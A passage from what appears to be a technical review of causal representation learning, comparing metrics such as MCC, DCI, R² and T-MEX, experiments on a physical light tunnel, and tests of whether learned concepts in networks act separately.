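| Association | Predict refusals from a layer's activations | Information about refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
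| Intervention | Replace the activations and count refusals | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, and it will work on new attacks |
| Counterfactual | Take one harmful request that the model answered, and ask which change would have made it refuse | This change would have caused a refusal in this case | The same change would work for other requests |

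A layer's activations could predict refusals without causing them, for example if an earlier layer affects both the activations and the answer by separate routes. Intervening on the activations can reveal this. But even a successful intervention does not show that the layer is necessary, because the model may have other ways to refuse.

To work out a counterfactual, a researcher has to infer everything that determined the original answer, change one thing, and find the new answer with the rest held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that standard experiments, which copy activations from one run into another, lack the causal model that this requires. That requirement seems too strict for raw activations. If the prompt, weights and random numbers stay the same, rerunning the model with one activation changed shows what it would have answered. A causal model is still needed when the change is to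 a concept, such as harmfulness, because related concepts may have to change with it, as with the heated metal.

The steering experiments with sparse shift autoencoders provide evidence from interventions. They show that a direction can control the gender of pronouns under the tested conditions, but not that the model normally uses this direction to determine their gender. The refusal study by Goyal and colleagues and the "appeals" example provide evidence of association.

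Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports, often because they use verbs such as "encodes". The count depends on how strongly one reads those verbs, and the researchers attribute the problem more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

### Whether it is enough that a method works

Some interpretability researchers think that guarantees matter less than results, and propose judging methods by how well they do on practical test tasks. The position paper replies that success on a test may not carry over to new conditions, citing edits to a model's knowledge that fail when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. Success on a test task is evidence about other conditions only if the task rules out explanations that would pass it but fail elsewhere.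 Researchers can use identifiability theory to work out which assumption to check and what failure to expect if it is wrong.

The review example supports this reply. A direction for "positive film review" would pass every test made from the two kinds of review but fail on positive restaurant reviews. Someone who knew the condition on pairs could predict this failure and collect the missing texts.

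The reply is weaker when nobody can check the assumption. A user can find texts that share a topic and differ in sentiment, but cannot easily confirm that a model's concepts have sparse effects or that the next token hardly changes the concepts' probabilities. A guarantee based on assumptions like these gives little reassurance by itself, so the user still has to test the result on new data, for example by checking whether the recovered concepts can vary independently.

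The strength of the guarantee needed also depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a linear classifier works even if the concepts are linearly mixed, since it can learn to undo the mixture. Steering may require only the right group of variables, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires each variable to be separated from the others. Naming individual variables also requires this separation, because of the no-mixing condition.

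## Checking a match and recognising failure

Researchers who develop encoders usually test them on data with known causal variables and report one summary score. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and a closely related field. Of these, 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient, nine on R² and two on DCI. All three scores can be high even when the learned variables can't safely be matched to human concepts.

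### Two standard scores

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each causal variable with one learned variable and averages the correlations, ignoring their signs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{d}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big|\text{Corr}(G_i, M_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

The score uses the pairing with the highest total. A score of 1 means every causal variable is a straight-line function of its partner. With Spearman correlation, any monotone relation also scores 1. Someone who has only concept labels can use C in place of G.

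DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A predictor learns to estimate each causal variable from all the learned variables, and we record how important each learned variable is for each estimate. If p_ij is the share of M_i's importance that goes to causal variable j, the disentanglement of M_i is

$$D_i = 1 + \frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$$

The score for M_i is 1 if M_i is useful for predicting only one causal variable, and 0 if it is equally useful for predicting all of them. If there are two causal variables and M_i's importance is split 90% to 10% between them, the score is 0.53. The overall score is the average across learned variables, weighted by their importance.

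Completeness applies the same formula in the other direction and is high if only one learned variable is used to predict a causal variable. If a network with four learned variables stores an angle as a sine and a cosine, the angle's completeness is about 0.5, even though neither of those two variables mixes the angle with another causal variable. Informativeness is how accurately the learned variables predict the causal variables.

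### How correlation hides mixing

Suppose that the lamp stands at the right end of the table, so the light on the block increases as the block moves right. Position and light each have a variance of one, and their correlation is ρ. An encoder computes

$$M_1 = G_{\text{position}} + 0.5\,G_{\text{light}}, \qquad M_2 = 0.5\,G_{\text{position}} + G_{\text{light}}$$

Both variables break the no-mixing condition. If someone dims the lamp by one unit without touching the block, the variable that we would name "position" falls by 0.5. But the correlation of each learned variable with its partner is

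$$\frac{1+0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25+\rho}}$$

which gets close to 1 when position and light are strongly correlated. The table shows the scores of this encoder. For DCI, the predictor is a linear regression, and importance is the size of a coefficient.

| Correlation of position and light | MCC | DCI disentanglement | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

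An encoder that separated the variables perfectly would have an MCC of 1, so at a correlation of 0.9 the MCC barely distinguishes the two encoders. Joshi and colleagues derive the same kind of formula and state that the MCC of a mixed encoder approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1 or −1. One exception is the scaled sum and difference, whose MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.63 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.8. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a similar example of two mixed variables and say that their MCC is 1, but the formula gives 1 only in the limit of perfect correlation.

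DCI detects the mixing in this example, but it is so strict that its score gives little indication of how much mixing there is. The encoder scores 0.08, close to the 0 that an even mixture would score, although each learned variable contains twice as much of one causal variable as of the other. Joshi and colleagues count this as a failure of the metric too, because such a low score is hard to distinguish from that of an encoder that has learned nothing.

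For correlated variables, they recommend R², the share of each causal variable's variance that a regression on all the learned variables explains. Correlation doesn't inflate this score when the encoder keeps all the variables. But R² is 1 in every row of the table because a regression can undo the mixing. A high R² shows that the learned variables together contain the information, which is not enough to name them individually.

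Calculating R² for one learned variable at a time makes correlation a problem again. Yao and colleagues point out that a variable that captures position perfectly also predicts light if position affects light. If the correlation between position and light is 0.9, the variable explains 81% of the variance in light, even though it encodes only position.

### Missing, spread-out and random variables

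Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on encoders constructed by formula, so any failure came from the score, not training. One encoder kept only one of ten independent causal variables. Its MCC was 1, because MCC averaged only over matched pairs, while its R² was correctly about 0.1. The paper is inconsistent about DCI. It proves that the disentanglement score stays at 1 with unlimited data, because a causal variable that nothing predicts gets no weight, but it also describes an experiment in which the score declined steadily.

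An encoder can drop a variable without losing information if the remaining variables determine it. In an electric circuit, voltage equals current times resistance, so an encoder that stores current and resistance doesn't need a separate variable for voltage. R² and DCI detected redundancy when one variable was the cube of another, but no score detected it when a variable depended on two others together, as voltage does.

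The scores are also unreliable when there are more learned variables than causal ones, which is normal for language models. When Joshi and colleagues spread each causal variable over two learned variables, such as a sine and a cosine, the MCC was about 0.85. With ten learned variables each, it was about 0.65, even though no information was lost and no causal variables were mixed. The DCI disentanglement score can instead be too high. For a thoroughly mixed encoder, it rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of learned variables went from 1.5 to 10 times the number of causal ones.

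Even random numbers can get a high MCC, because the score picks the best partner from many candidates. In one test with half as many learned variables as samples, pure noise scored 0.83. For m learned variables and n samples, the expected score of noise is at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{n}}$$

Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC is unreliable when m is more than a tenth of n, but judging by their formula, this ratio is a poor guide. The formula gives about 0.21 for ten variables and 100 samples, and about 0.20 for 4,096 variables and 400 samples, although the second ratio is a hundred times larger. They also recommend calculating the same score for random variables, with the same numbers of variables and samples, and reporting it alongside the real one, which is safer. This matters when concepts are matched with few labels, because the formula gives 0.48 for ten variables and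 20 labels.

### Judging a variable as a measuring instrument

Yao and colleagues treat a learned variable as an instrument that measures a causal variable. Whether it is good enough depends on the question, just as a thermometer with an unfamiliar scale can show which of two rooms is warmer but not how many degrees a heater adds. If a hidden variable affects both a treatment and its outcome, an estimate of the treatment's effect has to correct for it, and any invertible function of the hidden variable is enough to do that. If the hidden variable is itself the outcome, the scale matters too.

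Their test checks whether an instrument measures anything it should not. A variable for position may correlate with the light, but among pictures with the same position it should be unrelated to the light. In general, if M_j is not supposed to measure G_i, then

$$M_j \perp G_i \mid G_{-i}$$

which means that M_j and G_i are independent once we know all the other causal variables. A statistical test checks this for every pair, and the score, called T-MEX, counts the pairs for which the result differs from what we expect. The mixed encoder above would fail at any correlation below 1, given enough data. Even at a correlation of 0.9, position leaves 19% of the light's variance unexplained, and M₁ still varies with that part.

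In a simulation, Yao and colleagues compared three encoders that each had to measure one hidden variable and ignore two others. They made the third encoder by mixing the two unwanted variables into the output of the well-trained one.

| Encoder | T-MEX (lower is better) | R², intended variable | R², unwanted variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Poorly trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 and 0.87 |
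| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 and 0.66 |

The well-trained encoder's variable predicts the unwanted variables better than the deliberately mixed one does, so it would look less pure if judged by R². T-MEX ranks the encoders correctly. Its average score for the best encoder is 0.12, close to the 0.1 false alarms expected from two tests at the 5% level. The encoders with higher T-MEX scores also gave more biased estimates of a treatment's effect.

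They also applied the test to videos of groups of three ants, from a randomised experiment on whether exposure to a pathogen changes how much they groom. They trained 2,400 models to recognise grooming and compared those with an accuracy above 80%. A good measure of grooming should contain no information about the exposure beyond what the grooming itself explains. Even among these accurate models, those that failed the test gave more biased estimates of the effect (p = 0.0047).

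T-MEX requires values for all the causal variables involved. The simulation used 4,096 observations per test. With only 20 labels, the test would miss most mixing. T-MEX also can't separate a cow from a mountain if the two always appear together, because the mountain doesn't vary once we know about the cow. Joshi and colleagues found that T-MEX does not fully meet any of their four requirements for a score, which concern correlated, missing, surplus and random variables.

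### A test on physical equipment

A score also depends on the test data, and most encoders have been tested only on simulated data. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses data from a light tunnel, a long chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera behind two polarising filters. The five causal variables are the brightness settings of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs and the angles of the two filters. The filters dim the light according to the angle between them, and reflections at the edge of the image show each filter's position. Other sensors measure the light, the lamp's electric current and the angles.

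A computer sets the five values, so the researchers know them exactly. A network trained with labels recovered all five from new images, which shows that the images contain the information. The researchers also built a simulator that produced similar images without noise. They then tried three methods, each from five random starts.

The first was a contrastive method that compares ordinary images with images from interventions on each variable. It received 60,000 images. On simulated images, its MCC was 0.89, and its causal graph differed from the true one by two arrows. On real images, the MCC fell to 0.29, the graph was wrong by 7.6 arrows on average, and the five runs produced very different graphs. The method assumes that the same settings always produce the same image, so noise in the real images probably caused these failures.

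The second was a multiview method, which looks for what several sensors have in common. It recovered the lamp's colour settings from the images and the light sensors, but failed to recover the filter angles from the images and the angle sensors, even though the angle sensors measure the angles almost directly. The part of the network that processed the images had not picked up the angles. Results on simulated images were similar, so noise cannot be the main reason.

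CITRIS, which learns from sequences with a log of interventions, failed on both real and simulated images. Each group of learned variables explained only about 9% of the variance of its causal variable on the real images and 12% on the simulated ones. Gamella and colleagues did not find the reason. They had left out one step of the original experiments, which used the true causal values to select the best model, because a real user would not have those values. CITRIS had done much better on computer-generated images of rotating objects, so a method that succeeds on one benchmark can evidently fail even on a visually simpler one.

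These results are strong evidence that an encoder can fail on real photographs even when a theorem covers it. They are weaker evidence against the theorems, since training may have failed for reasons outside the theory, such as the network's architecture. The researchers also chose the causal relations between the equipment's settings, so the equipment tests only the step from causal variables to images. *CausalVerse* (2025) offers a broader benchmark, with 3 to 129 variables per scene, but its scenes are simulated.

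### Whether recovered concepts act separately

Good scores do not guarantee that changing one learned variable changes only one concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* tested this on sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The researchers trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. DCI disentanglement and informativeness were high, so most learned variables responded to one concept. Completeness was low, and predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten variables.

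For each concept value, such as "positive", they picked the variable that correlated with it most, set it to five times its highest normal value, and used classifiers on the model's last layer to measure what changed. They then divided the effect on the intended value by the sum of the effects on all values of the other three concepts. This ratio averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the autoencoder and the model. The side effects together were therefore larger than the intended effect, but they were spread over seven to nine other values. At a ratio of 0.5, a typical side effect was about a quarter of the intended one. Setting a variable this high may also cause side effects that a smaller increase would not.

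Changing two variables at once had almost exactly the same effect as changing each separately and adding the results. The side effects therefore came from individual variables, each of which affected several concepts, rather than from interactions between variables. One possible explanation, which the paper takes from earlier research, is that the variables that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output.

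*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the concepts that a network reports are the ones that drive its output. In one task, a network steers an aircraft that follows another, using the concepts "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive". Exactly two of these apply at any moment. The researchers took pairs of situations that differed in one respect, such as climbing instead of diving, and copied the concept variables one at a time from one situation to the other. This showed how much of the change in steering passed through variables whose labels had stayed the same. If a concept is absent from both situations, its variable should pass on none of the change.

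An earlier network design predicted the concepts with 91% and 98% accuracy for the two pairs and had a DCI disentanglement of 0.998. Even so, only 50% of the measured effect passed through concepts that were present, the same share as if the effect were spread evenly over the four variables. This looks like concept leakage that DCI did not detect. However, a network with tiny side effects could also score 50%, because the score measures the share of the effect and not its size.

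Their own design reached 94% with extra training terms that penalise the effect of absent concepts, and 88% without them. They also report that iVAE had a perfect disentanglement score but a share of only 48%. This is weak evidence because iVAE's concept predictions were no better than guessing, so its variables may simply have had the wrong names.

On the bird photographs, the researchers set each concept to "absent" in turn. In a concept bottleneck model, present concepts accounted for 42% of the changes in the output, although only about seven of the 112 concepts are present in a typical picture. A present concept therefore had roughly ten times the effect of an absent one.

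Two further tests on the aircraft show why concept accuracy is not a sufficient check. When 10% of the concept labels were wrong, accuracy barely changed, but the share for present concepts fell from 97% to 72%. When the researchers added a placebo concept and left out the extra training terms, the placebo accounted for 98% of the measured effect, even though the model still predicted the other concepts accurately.

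### Five checks in order

The following checks go from cheap to demanding, and a failure at one usually makes the later ones hard to interpret.

The first check is to test the alignment map on labels that weren't used to fit it. Its score should be clearly higher than the scores of random variables and of the second-best learned variable. If it isn't, we can train a flexible predictor on all the learned variables, and then another on the pictures, as Gamella and colleagues did. The stage at which prediction starts to work shows where the concept was lost.

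Next, we can break the correlation in the training data by labelling unusual combinations, such as cows on beaches or brightly lit blocks far from the lamp. For the mixed encoder above, the MCC is 0.99 when the variables have a correlation of 0.9, but falls to 0.89 when they are independent.

The third check is to train the encoder again from several random starts and pair the variables of one run with those of another. This takes computing time but no labels. Agreement between runs is necessary but doesn't prove that the variables are correct. On the simulated light-tunnel images, for example, all five runs of the contrastive method got exactly two arrows of the causal graph wrong.

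The fourth check is to change one thing in the scene while holding fixed any other concepts it affects, and see which learned variables respond. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) omits a common robustness score from its tests on physical systems because the score would penalise a model for learning that one variable affects another.

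The last check is to change the learned variable inside the network and measure the effect on the output and on as many other concepts as possible. This check is needed only to explain or control the network's decisions. Making the same change to a placebo concept or a random direction shows how large an effect to expect from any disturbance.

| Check | Symptom of failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
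| Held-out labels | The map fits its own labels but not new ones | Too few labels, or too flexible a conversion |
| | Only several variables together predict the concept | The encoder has mixed the concept with others or spread it out |
| | Only a predictor trained on the pictures succeeds | The encoder has lost the concept |
| Broken correlation | Accuracy falls on unusual combinations | The variable contains, or is, the companion concept |
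| Different random starts | Variables or causal arrows change between runs | The data do not determine them, or training gets stuck |
| Intervention on the scene | Variables for concepts held fixed also change | Mixing, or a change that altered more than intended |
| Effect on the output | The output stays the same | The network does not use the variable, or has other copies of the concept |
| | Other concepts change too | The variable affects several concepts, or the network links them causally |
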